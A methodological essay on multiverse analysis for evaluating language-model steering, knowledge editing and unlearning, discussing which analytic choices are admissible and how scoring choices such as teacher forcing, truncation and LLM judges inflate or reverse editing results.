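The toy example is designed to make a regression without interaction terms fail, but such a regression can also fit real data poorly. It explains about 82% of the variance in the fertility multiverse and only 49% in the hurricane one. Rewolinski and colleagues also cite a reanalysis by Saltelli and colleagues of a study in which many teams analysed the same data. Interactions accounted for most of the variation there. Short and colleagues are more hopeful about using machine-learning models to rank decisions. The disagreement matters less than it appears to, because the better method depends on how many specifications the analyst has run. A direct calculation is better once every specification has been run, since there is nothing left to predict. If the analyst has run only a sample, many of the matched comparisons are missing and some kind of model may be unavoidable.

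Variance describes changes in the size of an effect, but readers often care more about changes in the conclusion. The analyst can measure these by fixing one decision and calculating how the flip rate changes. The flip rate among the eight specifications with judges is 0.46. Fixing the template at plain text lowers it to 0, because all four remaining specifications find that steering works, while fixing it at chat raises it to 0.83. It is better to report these two rates separately, because their average of 0.42 would suggest that the template hardly matters. The analyst can also count the backgrounds in which changing only one decision alters the conclusion, as Cassee and Feldt did for their software study. Switching the template changes the conclusion in two of four backgrounds, switching the cut-off also in two, and switching the judge in one.

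All these figures depend on which options the team lists. If it had considered cut-offs of 6 and 7 instead of 6 and 8, the cut-off would probably have looked less important. A large share of the variance shows where the team needs a better argument or a better measurement, not which option is right. Steegen and colleagues call using these improvements to remove options *deflating* the multiverse. Much of the fluctuation in the fertility results came from the ambiguous answer about dating or being involved with one partner. A clearer question would have removed that decision and cut the first study's multiverse from 120 datasets to 40. The steering team could have people rate a sample of replies to find out which cut-off best matches what readers consider formal, and then drop the other.

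## Which choices belong in the multiverse?

The steering example did not justify its list of options. Steering counted as working under six of the ten specifications, but that count means little unless both templates, both judges, the word list and both cut-offs belonged in the analysis. Short and colleagues call a specification *defensible* if a researcher could justify it to peer reviewers as the only analysis in a paper. Specifications are *equivalent* if they are interchangeable for the question at hand. Equivalence is stricter, because two defensible analyses may answer different questions, or one may be clearly better than the other.

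An *admissible choice* is an option that answers the same question about as well as its alternatives and uses only information available in real use. The second condition excludes teacher forcing from a multiverse about how an edited model behaves in practice, because nobody gives a deployed model the correct earlier words of its answer.

### Equivalent, non-equivalent and uncertain options

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, give three reasons to expect different answers from two options before seeing any results. One option may measure the intended quantity better, the two may estimate different effects, or one may be less precise, often because it discards more data. For example, in a study of generosity that they discuss, the sample ranged from 114 to 300 people depending on the exclusion rules.

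They use these criteria to sort decisions into three types:

- Type E (equivalence): evidence and theory indicate that the options are practically interchangeable.
- Type N (non-equivalence): the options differ in a known way, and some are better justified than others for the effect of interest.
- Type U (uncertainty): the researcher has no good reason to expect either equivalence or non-equivalence, or suspects a difference but can't tell which option is better.

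Only equivalent options, meaning those that estimate the same quantity about equally well, can go into one multiverse without further argument. Their median is a sensible summary, and their spread shows how much an arbitrary choice matters. If some options are known to be worse, the median depends on how many of them the analyst happened to list. If the analyst is uncertain whether two options are equivalent, one may be right and the other wrong, and there may be no reason to believe a value halfway between them. Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend examining uncertain alternatives separately, as open exploration.

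Options that change the estimand belong in separate multiverses, even when each option is sound. Suppose steering garbles the replies to 40 of 100 prompts, and 45 of the other 60 replies are formal. Without steering, all 100 replies are readable and 50 are formal. An analyst who counts garbled replies as not formal finds that steering lowers the share of formal replies from 50% to 45%, while one who drops them finds that it raises the share from 50% to 75%.

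Now suppose that 45 of the unsteered replies to those same 60 prompts were also formal. Steering then made no overall difference on the prompts where the text stayed readable, and the 25-point gain came from removing 40 prompts that rarely got formal replies even without steering. The loss of 5 points correctly measures the change in what users would receive, and zero correctly measures the effect on prompts where the text stays readable. The 25-point gain measures neither. Putting all three numbers on one specification curve would make the measurement of formality look far less certain than it is.

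### Settings of the intervention and settings of the measurement

Some decisions determine what the researchers do to the model, while others determine how they measure the result. The intervention includes the strength and layer in steering, the algorithm in editing, and the length of training in unlearning. Changing any of these creates a different intervention, whose actual effect may differ.

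For example, suppose steering changes the share of formal replies by 2, 9, 15 and −20 points at strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The share drops at 8 because steering that strongly garbles the text. All four results can be correct. Their median of 5.5 points is not the effect at any of these strengths, and it would fall to 2 if the team also tried a strength of 16 and got another −20. A *dose-response curve*, which plots the effect against the strength, shows the effect growing and then reversing. The team can run the measurement multiverse at each strength and draw the results as a band around the curve.

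If the team needs a single number, it can instead state a rule for selecting the layer and strength. It might consider only settings that leave at least 95% of replies readable, choose the one with the largest effect on one set of prompts, and then measure that setting's effect on new prompts. The estimand is then the effect of steering tuned by that rule.

The table applies these distinctions to ten common decisions. Del Giudice and Gangestad wrote for psychologists and did not discuss language models, so the classifications extend their criteria to a new field. A decision may need to be classified differently for a particular claim.

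| Decision | Usual classification | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt template | Equivalent if the wordings make the same request | Vary within one multiverse |
| Chat format | Non-equivalent if users reach the model only through a chat template | Use the format of real use; test plain text separately if it matters |
| LLM judge | Uncertain until the analyst compares the judges with human raters | Pool judges of similar accuracy and drop clearly worse ones |
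| Fluency cut-off | Non-equivalent, because dropping replies changes the estimand | Keep every reply and count unreadable ones as failures; vary only where "unreadable" begins |
| Success threshold | Equivalent for close values; distant values define different kinds of success | Show the effect across the range of thresholds |
| Score normalisation | Non-equivalent, because absolute and relative changes are different estimands | Run one multiverse per scale |
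| Steering strength | Intervention setting | Plot a dose-response curve or state a selection rule |
| Layer | Intervention setting | Report results by layer or state a selection rule |
| Random seed | Equivalent, but a source of noise and not an analytic choice | Average repeated runs within each specification and report their variation as error |
| Answer truncation | Non-equivalent if a limit cuts off many answers | Vary only among limits that nearly all replies fit within |

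The choice of normalisation can reverse a comparison. If steering raises the share of formal replies from 10% to 20% in one model and from 50% to 70% in another, the second model gains more in percentage points (20 against 10), but the first gains more relative to its starting level (100% against 40%).

Seeds need separate treatment because no seed is more correct than another. *IPMAN* (Linde, Sun and Chan, 2026), a paper on plotting multiverses, describes a study that tested claims based on topic modelling, the automatic sorting of texts into themes, by running each specification three times with different seeds. For one claim, all the analytic decisions together explained only 58% of the variance in the results. Without repeated runs, the analysts might have attributed variation from the seeds to one of those decisions.

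When it is unclear which LLM judges are valid, the analyst can often find out by testing them. Del Giudice and Gangestad allow researchers to check whether a measure is valid after collecting the data, as long as the check doesn't use the effect under study. The steering team may therefore drop a judge that agrees poorly with human ratings of formality, but may not drop one just because it shows a small steering effect.

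Combining measures can also be better than choosing between them. In one of their examples, four measures each correlate 0.60 with the quantity of interest, and their sum correlates 0.83 with it, assuming independent errors. LLM judges probably share some errors, so averaging them would help less, but the average may still belong in the multiverse ahead of any single judge.

### False robustness and false fragility

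Suppose four distinct specifications give effects of 10, 1, 0 and −2 points, and only the 10 counts as success, so steering works under 25% of them. The successful specification uses a judge that rates replies in whole numbers, and it counts a reply as formal if the rating is 6 or higher. If the analyst adds cut-offs of 5.1, 5.2 and so on up to 5.9, the multiverse gains nine specifications with the same result, because no rating falls between 5 and 6. Steering now works under 10 of 13 specifications, or 77%, and the median effect has risen from 0.5 to 10.

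Ten paraphrases of one judge's instructions could distort the share in much the same way as these obvious copies, and they are easier to miss. Simonsohn and colleagues ask for specifications to be "non-redundant" for this reason. Grouping the near-copies and giving each group equal weight brings the share back to a quarter.

Poor options distort the result in the opposite direction. Suppose three sound specifications give 9, 10 and 11 points. If the analyst adds nine that use word lists too short to catch most formal replies, and each gives about 1 point, the median falls from 10 to 1, although the evidence for steering hasn't changed. A few bad options can also affect most of the specifications. If each of five decisions has one good option and one bad one, only one of the 32 combinations uses the good option throughout.

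Del Giudice and Gangestad show this with simulated data on 300 people in whom inflammation directly raises depression, with a true effect of 0.20 on a standardised scale. They mechanically combined 19 ways of measuring inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and four ways of handling outliers, which gave 1,216 specifications. The median estimate was 0.01, and only 27% of the estimates were statistically significant, some of them negative. An analyst who trusted that median would conclude that inflammation has no effect.

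Much of the damage came from controlling for fatigue, which both inflammation and depression cause in the simulation. Among equally tired people, those with less inflammation tend to be more depressed, since something else must account for their tiredness. Controlling for fatigue therefore creates a negative association that can cancel out the real effect. When Del Giudice and Gangestad judged each decision on its merits and left fatigue out, the six remaining specifications all gave significant positive estimates between 0.14 and 0.16. These fall short of 0.20 because the measures of inflammation are imperfect.

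### Billions of regressions or a few thoughtful models?

Political scientists and sociologists have had this argument on a much larger scale. In *Estimating the extent and sources of model uncertainty in political science*, Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) calculated more than 3.6 billion estimates across four topics, nearly all of them for one topic, the generosity of welfare states in 33 countries. For that topic, they combined 262,143 sets of explanatory variables with 1,512 combinations of other choices, such as the countries, the period and the measure of generosity. This produced 396,360,216 regressions, each with an estimate for every variable in it. Most variables were significant in only 20% to 40% of their estimates, and almost all had both positive and negative estimates.

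The sociologist Katrin Auspurg objected in a letter to PNAS that including unjustified models can vastly overstate uncertainty and hide robust findings, and argued for "a few thoughtful models" instead (Quantitative Social Research, *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg*, 2025). *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (Okubo, 2026) reports that Auspurg would exclude inferior estimation methods, non-equivalent samples and measures, and models that omit common causes or control for consequences of the supposed cause. In Auspurg's reanalysis of one application, 1,152 of 92,160 specifications (1.25%) met these criteria.

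In *Reply to Auspurg*, Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) answer that researchers disagree about which choices are justified. For example, researchers use several rival indices of democracy, and a theory of the welfare state might apply to all OECD countries, to the EU or only to Western Europe. Narrowing the list of choices could assume away the uncertainty that the analysis should explore. They also point out that more than 65% of the estimates are non-significant even in Auspurg's restricted set, and conclude that the positive link between union membership and social spending is still a fragile finding.

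That percentage doesn't settle the matter, because a real effect measured imprecisely could be positive in every specification but significant in only a third of them. The two sides also partly use different standards. Auspurg's is whether sound analyses give similar estimates, while the reply's is how many of those estimates are significant.

When Ganslmeier and Vlandas kept only the 10% of models that fitted the data best, the shares of significant results barely changed. But a good fit does not make a model suitable for estimating an effect. In Del Giudice and Gangestad's simulation, fatigue has a correlation of 0.65 with depression, so including it improves the fit but distorts the estimate.

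The case for a short list of choices is stronger for interventions on language models than in political science. Political scientists can't rerun the history of the welfare state, but an analyst of language models can settle many uncertain decisions by asking people to rate 200 replies or counting how many answers a length limit cuts off. Ganslmeier and Vlandas are still right about measurement. In their data, the choice of outcome measure and sample mattered more than the choice of control variables. The corresponding choices for language models are the scoring method and the test items. If people disagree about what formality is, ratings won't reduce the list to one measure.

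### Causal graphs, weights and separate curves

Okubo offers a way to handle disagreements that the data can't resolve. For each serious position in the dispute, the analyst draws a *causal graph*, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. A mathematical rule then determines which sets of control variables can recover the effect if that graph is correct, which replaces arguing about which variables look reasonable. The analyst runs a separate multiverse for each graph, using only those sets, and compares the results.

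Del Giudice and Gangestad did this by hand for fatigue. Under an alternative graph, inflammation causes fatigue and fatigue causes depression, so an analyst interested in the direct effect of inflammation should control for fatigue. Both graphs fit the simulated data equally well. The alternative graph also leads to six specifications, with estimates between −0.04 and 0.01. Estimates vary little within each multiverse, but the two multiverses contradict each other.

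Okubo splits the overall variance accordingly. If graph *g* has weight *w_g*, and its specifications have mean μ_g and variance v_g, the total variance is

Σ w_g v_g + Σ w_g (μ_g − μ̄)²,

where μ̄ is the weighted mean of the μ_g. The first sum is the variation within graphs, and the second is the variation between them. In the fatigue example the means are about 0.15 and −0.02. With equal weights, the between-graph part is about 0.085² = 0.0072, while the narrow ranges keep the within-graph part below 0.0004. Roughly 95% of the variance therefore comes from a single causal question, and trying more outlier rules would not answer it. A high percentage isn't always a sign of real disagreement, though. In one of Okubo's simulations the graphs did not truly disagree, but sampling noise alone gave a median between-graph share of 49%. Okubo therefore advises readers to look first at the differences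 between the graphs' estimates and the uncertainty of those differences.

In Okubo's reanalysis of the extra pay that union members receive, the result looked fragile when the specifications were pooled. The average estimate was only 1.05 times a standard error that includes the variation between specifications, below the usual standard of 2, and one estimate in five was negative. Yet the estimate was positive and significant under each of six causal graphs, which differ on questions such as whether occupation affects who joins a union or membership affects people's occupations. Under a seventh graph, in which each affects the other, no set of controls in the data can recover the effect, so the positive conclusion depends on ruling that graph out. The effect of feminine hurricane names, by contrast, remained weak and rarely significant under every graph that Okubo tried.

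Experiments on models need fewer control variables because the researcher decides which replies get steered, but adjusting for something that the intervention changes can still distort the estimated effect. Dropping garbled replies is one example. Reply length is a harder case. If steering makes replies longer, and thoroughness is part of what makes them formal, then comparing only replies of equal length removes part of the effect. If length merely biases the judge, ignoring it overstates the effect. These assumptions imply different causal graphs, so each needs its own specification curve, at least until the team finds out how people rate long and short replies.

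Analysts could also keep every specification and give better ones more weight. The sociologist Adam Slez proposed weighting models by how well they fit the data. Cristobal Young replied that this amounts to selecting a model, since one model in Slez's example received 94% of the weight. Evaluations of interventions usually have no comparable measure of fit, but an analyst could weight judges by their agreement with human raters. Weighting does not help when specifications have different estimands, because a weighted average of answers to different questions still has no clear meaning.

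*How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (Prallon, 2026) proposes a "robustness radius" for cases where it is unclear how much the estimands differ. The radius measures how far the estimands of the robustness checks are from that of the main analysis, accounting for sampling error and the correlation between analyses.

### Flaws that every specification shares

A multiverse can't reveal an error that all its specifications share. The six specifications that control for fatigue all wrongly show that inflammation has almost no effect, so a multiverse containing only those six would look robust. Auspurg and Brüderl also argue in *Theory-Guided Research* that the analysis checks robustness "inside" a given set of controls, so it can't reveal bias from a variable that nobody included.

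In evaluations of language models, every specification in a multiverse can easily share the same flaw. An unlearning team might vary the template, the metric and the threshold but ask every question in English. A model that fails those questions but still answers them in French would pass under every specification. An editing team might check for side effects only on facts unrelated to the edit, and so miss damage to closely related ones. To find such flaws, researchers need evidence from outside the multiverse, such as a new kind of test or a case where they already know the right answer. For example, the unlearning team could run its whole evaluation on a model that has only been trained to refuse the test questions. If that model also passes, the evaluation can't distinguish refusal from unlearning.

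### Choosing the multiverse to get the result

The choice of which specifications to include can decide the result. If the steering team argues that only the chat template matches real use, two of the five remaining specifications show success, and the median effect drops from 7 points to 2. If it argues that plain text is a cleaner test, four of the five plain-text specifications show success, and the median rises to 11. Both arguments sound reasonable, so a team that has already seen the results could pick the one that favors its method.

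Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, warn that researchers may classify options as equivalent or not depending on which supports their result. Even without this bias, researchers may end up with different multiverses. The paper cites a dispute over how strongly teenagers' use of digital technology is associated with their well-being. Orben and Przybylski ran a specification-curve analysis on three datasets and concluded that any association is small. Twenge and colleagues ran their own on the same datasets and found a substantial negative association. Part of the disagreement is about the estimand, because Twenge and colleagues looked specifically at girls and social media.

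Someone who wants to make a finding look solid can add near-copies of favourable specifications, and someone who wants to discredit it can add poor ones. Readers are more likely to miss this when a report gives only the distribution of results. Around a quarter of the multiverse analyses in a review by Modrák, cited by Linde and colleagues in *IPMAN*, treated the individual specifications as less relevant than the estimates. Large multiverses also take little effort to produce now, because an AI agent can already take a paper, identify its decision points and vary them, as Jessica Hullman notes in the blog post *What a multiverse good for anyway?* Hullman sees no reason to expect researchers to agree on a multiverse more easily than on a single analysis.

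A broad and uneven list of choices can be appropriate. Rohrer and colleagues accept different estimands in a multiverse meant to criticise a study by showing what its authors might plausibly have reported. But such a list would be a poor basis for estimating how well steering works.

When a full multiverse would take too much computation, Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Making Uncertainty Visible* a smaller one that covers the most important decisions. They note that choosing those decisions is itself a degree of freedom, so they want researchers to register the list in advance. It also helps to write down why each option was kept or rejected, because a critic can then dispute a particular reason and recalculate the result without the option in question. Okubo suggests asking the colleague most likely to dispute a finding to draw the causal graph under which it would fail,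 and including that graph if it is defensible. For the steering team, this colleague might be someone who suspects that the judges simply reward long replies.

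## How much do editing results depend on how answers are scored?

Many researchers who edit models give the edited model help from the correct answer during scoring, which wouldn't be available in real use. Without that help, the success rate of some methods falls from nearly 100% to almost zero, and a different method can score highest.

### Reliability, generalisation and locality

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines the three usual scores as shares of questions that pass a yes-or-no check. Reliability checks whether the edited model's most probable answer to an edited question is the new one, and generalisation checks the same for rewordings of that question. Locality checks whether the edited model's answer to an unrelated question is the same as the original model's. Some papers call these three scores "efficacy",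 "generality" and "specificity". A fourth score, portability, covers reasoning from the new fact. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) gives the example of editing a model to say that jazz comes from Indonesia. "Which country was jazz created in?" then tests generalisation, "What type of music does Hamid Drake play?" tests locality, and a question about the country where Drake's kind of music began tests portability.

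These definitions don't specify how to get an answer from the model or how closely that answer must match the expected one.

### From 96% to 39%

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much those two things matter. They built QAEdit, a benchmark of 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets, and used edits to correct a model's wrong answers. They compared six editing methods. FT-M trains the model briefly on the new answer. MEND uses a second network to turn a training step into a weight change. ROME changes one layer so that the subject of the question triggers the new answer, and MEMIT spreads such changes over several layers. GRACE leaves the weights unchanged and stores corrections in a lookup table. WISE keeps edits in a separate memory and sends each question to either that memory or the original one.

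Yang and colleagues applied these methods to Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b, making each edit on a fresh copy of the model. They scored the results twice, first with the method that was usual in editing research and then with a more realistic one. The table gives average reliability over all methods and models, excluding MEND on Llama-3-8b because the two are incompatible.

| Dataset | Usual evaluation | Realistic evaluation |
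|---|---|---|
| QAEdit | 95.6% | 38.9% |
| ZsRE | 95.6% | 43.8% |
| CounterFact | 96.5% | 55.7% |

The paper's headline figure of 38.5% is the QAEdit average for Llama-2-7b-chat alone. Scores also fell sharply on ZsRE and CounterFact, the field's older benchmarks, so QAEdit's harder questions can't be the main cause of the drop. Generalisation on QAEdit fell too, from 77.9% to 35.1%.

### Four differences between the evaluations

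| Module | Usual evaluation | Realistic evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The question alone | A task instruction, then the question |
| Generation | Teacher forcing | The model continues from its own words |
| Truncation | Output ends at the length of the correct answer | Output ends at a stop signal, such as a full stop or line break |
| Metric | Share of tokens that match the correct answer | An LLM judge rules the answer correct or incorrect |

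*Teacher forcing* means scoring a model while feeding it the correct earlier words of the answer in place of its own. Suppose a researcher edits a model to say that Watts Humphrey works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an example from *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026). Suppose also that the edit fails and the model still wants to answer "Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh". If each word is one token, teacher forcing works like this:

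| Step | What the model sees after the question | Its next word | Correct word | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Carnegie | Massachusetts | No |
| 2 | Massachusetts | Institute | Institute | Yes |
| 3 | Massachusetts Institute | of | of | Yes |
| 4 | Massachusetts Institute of | Technology | Technology | Yes |

The model scores 75% when it predicts each word of the answer after seeing the correct words before it. This score overstates what the model knows about where Humphrey works, because "Technology" is easy to guess after "Massachusetts Institute of". When the model writes freely, its first four words are "Carnegie Mellon University in", and it scores 0%.

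Jung and colleagues write the difference formally. For a question *x*, teacher forcing picks the token *v* that maximises p(*v* | *x*, *y*\*₍<j₎) at position *j*, where *y*\*₍<j₎ is the correct answer up to that point. Free generation, or *autoregressive decoding*, maximises p(*v* | *x*, *ŷ*₍<j₎), where *ŷ*₍<j₎ is what the model has written so far. If the model gets every token right under teacher forcing, both procedures produce the same text, so teacher forcing only helps a model that makes at least one mistake.

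Truncating a model's output to the length of the correct answer hides another kind of mistake, the errors that come after that point. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", although the target was only "April 1st".

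The token-matching metric gives partial credit. A model that freely wrote "Illinois Institute of Technology" would get 75% on the Humphrey question, because three of its four words are in the right place.

### Eight specifications of one experiment

Yang and colleagues also changed the four modules one step at a time, using 3,000 random QAEdit questions and five methods on Llama-3-8b. Together, their results cover most of a small multiverse. The scores below are theirs, but the counts, differences and error estimates are new calculations from those scores.

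Two options in each of four modules make 16 combinations, six of which are impossible. Four of these combine teacher forcing with a natural stop, which can't work because a model that is fed the correct answer word by word can't end its output on its own. The other two combine free generation and a natural stop with token matching, which needs an output as long as the correct answer. Yang and colleagues published eight of the ten possible combinations. The missing two would have an LLM judge score the teacher-forced output.

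| Task instruction | Generation | Output ends at | Metric | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Teacher forcing | Correct length | Token match | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.908 |
| Yes | Teacher forcing | Correct length | Token match | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.907 | 0.412 | 0.838 |
| No | Free | Correct length | Token match | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.929 | 0.996 | 0.765 |
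| Yes | Free | Correct length | Token match | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.036 | 0.592 |
| No | Free | Correct length | LLM judge | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.886 | 0.992 | 0.700 |
| Yes | Free | Correct length | LLM judge | 0.751 | 0.783 | 0.704 | 0.003 | 0.482 |
| No | Free | Natural stop | LLM judge | 0.202 | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.301 | 0.046 |
| Yes | Free | Natural stop | LLM judge | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.529 | 0.000 | 0.108 |

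ROME's reliability ranges from 0.478 to 0.985, and GRACE's from 0.000 to 0.998. GRACE is nearly perfect when the test prompt is identical to the editing prompt and the output stops at the right point, but adding a task instruction alone makes it fail.

ROME beats FT-M in four of the eight specifications, by 0.028 to 0.276, and FT-M leads in the other four, by 0.007 to 0.046. If this were a legitimate multiverse, two specifications drawn at random would disagree about which method is better 57% of the time.

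Six of the eight specifications are inadmissible because they use the correct answer at test time, either to feed it to the model or to decide where to cut the output. ROME beats FT-M in both of the other specifications, which use a natural stop.

Some of these differences are too small to measure reliably with 3,000 questions. The standard error of a difference between two independent scores is at most √(2 × 0.25 / 3,000) = 0.013, and it is smaller for scores near 0 or 1. FT-M's lead of 0.007 under teacher forcing with an instruction is about one standard error, so that specification has no clear winner. Counting "no clear winner" as a third kind of conclusion raises the flip rate from 0.57 to 0.68. ROME's lead of 0.028 in the most realistic specification is about 2.2 standard errors, just above the usual threshold. In the same row, FT-M and MEMIT are effectively tied, with a difference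 of 0.001. Every method was tested on the same questions, so scores for each question would allow a more precise comparison.

### Why the order of the checks matters

When the model has to stop by itself, instead of having its output cut at the correct length, FT-M's score falls from 1.000 to 0.202 without a task instruction, but only from 0.751 to 0.528 with one. The instruction apparently helps the model end its answer. Adding it lowers the judge's score for all five methods when the analyst cuts the output at the correct length, but raises the score for every method except GRACE when the model has to stop by itself.

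A researcher who changes one module at a time could therefore explain FT-M's fall from 1.000 to 0.528 in two ways. If the researcher changes the instruction first, natural stopping accounts for 0.223 of the total loss of 0.472. If the instruction changes last, natural stopping lowers the score by 0.798 and the instruction then raises it by 0.326. Both explanations are arithmetically correct, but seeing both requires the full table.

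Removing truncation lowers most of these scores more than removing teacher forcing does, although teacher forcing has drawn the most criticism. With an instruction, ROME's score falls by 0.079 when free generation replaces teacher forcing, and by another 0.227 when the model generates until it stops naturally. GRACE is the exception because its score is already close to zero under free generation. Separating the two effects is somewhat artificial, since teacher forcing also fixes the length of the output and so raises scores in both ways.

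Part of the truncation effect comes from the judge's instructions. Yang and colleagues told the judge to mark an answer as incorrect if the model repeats it, and gave the example of the names of Barack Obama's daughters written four times in a row. That rule is reasonable for estimating the share of replies that would satisfy a user, but an estimate of the share of edits that changed the model's answer about a fact should count a repeated correct answer as a success. The published scores don't separate repetition from false information, so a second set of judge instructions would be a useful addition to this multiverse.

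### Does the result hold elsewhere?

The two admissible specifications agree about Llama-3-8b on QAEdit, but the main experiment covered three models and three datasets. FT-M beats ROME in all nine combinations under the usual evaluation. Under the realistic evaluation, ROME wins five and FT-M four, so the unanimous result was misleading and neither method is better in general. For Mistral-7b on QAEdit, FT-M's lead of 0.007 is again about one standard error.

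The number of edits matters even more. Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 QAEdit edits in succession to each of the three models. FT-M's realistic reliability averaged 0.405 across the models, while ROME's was 0.001 on each. Because the number of edits is a setting of the intervention, these results belong alongside the single-edit results but shouldn't be averaged with them.

Two of the paper's own results also disagree. In the main experiment, ROME scored 0.691 on Llama-3-8b under the realistic evaluation, using all 10,467 questions that the unedited model had got wrong. In the experiment with 3,000 questions, it scored 0.556 with the same four settings. A random sample of that size should normally land within 0.02 of the full result. Under teacher forcing, the two experiments gave nearly the same score (0.987 and 0.985). The experiments probably differed in some fifth setting or in how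 the questions were drawn, and the realistic evaluation is more sensitive to that difference than teacher forcing is.

Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, found a similar reversal with other methods. They edited the older model GPT-J with batches of 16 facts from CounterFact. MEMIT ranked first of four methods (0.866) when success meant giving the new answer a higher probability than the old one. It ranked last (0.312) when they used teacher forcing and counted the tokens that the model ranked first. The unedited model scored 0.614 on the first measure and 0.095 on the second. The first measure is standard for CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues introduced before they developed MEMIT.

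### Exact match or an LLM judge?

Free-text answers can be scored with an exact-match rule or an LLM judge. An exact-match rule compares the model's answer with a reference answer, and some versions accept any output that contains the reference. An LLM judge takes the question, the reference and the model's answer, and decides whether the answer is right.

Exact match is fast and easy to reproduce. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) needed 1.82 minutes to score their outputs this way, compared with an estimated 651 minutes for a judge that handled one request at a time. Most editing targets also have fewer than five tokens, which leaves less room for rewording. But exact match rejects "MIT" if the reference is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", and a rule that accepts any output containing the answer can give credit by accident. In one example from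 Pohl and colleagues, the expected answer to where Alcide De Gasperi worked was Rome. The model's output gave his workplace as the Italian Parliament, but it was marked correct because it mentioned three sentences later that he was born in Rome.

An LLM judge can recognise "MIT" and ignore the birthplace, but its ratings depend on the model used and its instructions. Pohl and colleagues rated 200 examples by hand and compared LLM judges and string matching with those ratings. At 24 tokens per reply, string matching agreed with the human ratings in 88% to 92% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 90% to 96% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and only 63% to 76% for the smaller Mistral-7B-Instruct. String matching also produced more false successes once replies exceeded about 30 tokens. In three-quarters of the 200 examples, some method had produced a match only late in its reply, so the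 agreement rates don't represent ordinary outputs.

The choice of scoring method can also affect comparisons between editing methods. Gu and colleagues edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct with three newer methods and scored the edited model in several ways. The last column shows results from a multiple-choice test.

| Method | Exact match, teacher forcing | Exact match, free generation | LLM judge | Picks new answer in multiple choice |
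|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.7% | 18.1% | 34.0% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 58.9% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 56.6% | 37.3% |

Replacing exact match with the judge raises AlphaEdit's score by 6 points and lowers RLEdit's by 14, so no fixed correction converts one method's scores into the other's. RLEdit's lead over UltraEdit shrinks from 14 points to 2.3, about one standard error for 1,000 questions. A sensible evaluation would keep replies short, check both methods against a few hundred human ratings, and include both in the multiverse if they agree with people about equally well.

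### Locality against the wrong reference

Locality is defined as a comparison between the edited model and the original one, but researchers often compare the edited model with the answers in a dataset instead. Better text matching can't solve this problem, because the original model may never have produced those answers.

Liu and colleagues asked an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 unrelated questions from ZsRE and had an LLM judge check its replies. The replies agreed with the dataset for only about 33% of the questions. Under teacher forcing, the model got only slightly more of the answer tokens right on the questions where it agreed with the dataset (40.6%) than on the others (37.6%).

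The unedited model should have perfect locality, since it hasn't changed. But it scored only 38.6% on this measure, and nine out of ten editing methods scored higher after 2,000 edits, with AdaEdit the highest at 48.0%. The edits probably raised scores by teaching the model to answer in the short style of the dataset, not by improving its unrelated knowledge.

As an alternative, Liu and colleagues compare the model's next-token predictions before and after the edits. If S_k is the set of the *k* most probable next tokens after a question, their score is the share of tokens that the two sets have in common:

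|S_k(before) ∩ S_k(after)| / *k*.

AdaEdit has the best score on the old measure but one of the worst on the new one. With *k* = 1, it scores 13.8%, so the most probable first token changed for 86% of the unrelated questions.

To see which measures are more consistent, they ranked the ten methods on two datasets and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ was 0.10 for measures that use dataset answers and 0.82 for those that compare the model before and after editing. This comparison is slightly unfair, because one of the two correlations averaged to get 0.10 uses different measures on the two datasets. The other uses the same measure on both, and is still only 0.28.

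The new score also has a weakness because it uses only the first token of a reply. A model that used to begin "The Tudor dynasty was founded by Henry VII" counts as changed if it now begins "Henry VII", even though both replies give the same fact. The score measures change in behaviour, which fits the definition of locality, but an analyst who wants to measure lost knowledge would also need to compare the meaning of full replies.

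### Surface compliance

An edited model may write the new answer when responding freely but not choose it when the old answer is offered beside it. Gu and colleagues call this *surface compliance*. They test for it by asking the edited question again as a multiple-choice question, sometimes with an "uncertain" option.

AlphaEdit passes this test about as often as it passes exact match (79.4% and 78.0%). RLEdit falls from 72.5% on exact match to 41.9% on this test, and UltraEdit falls from 58.5% to 37.3%, only a few points above the unedited model's 33.7%. Changing the wording and order of the options moves the unedited model's rate by several points, so UltraEdit's small advantage over that model may not be real. RLEdit's 30-point drop is much too large to be explained by such changes.

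In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found comparable gaps with other questions. After MEMIT edited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ZsRE, 96.5% of the edits passed an exact match. When the researchers turned the new facts into statements and asked whether they were true, the model's answer was yes in only 48.8% of cases. They also tested negated prompts, and a model edited to answer that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English still tended to answer "English" after "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". For MEMIT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the rate of such answers was 87.0% on ZsRE but only 6.2% on another dataset.

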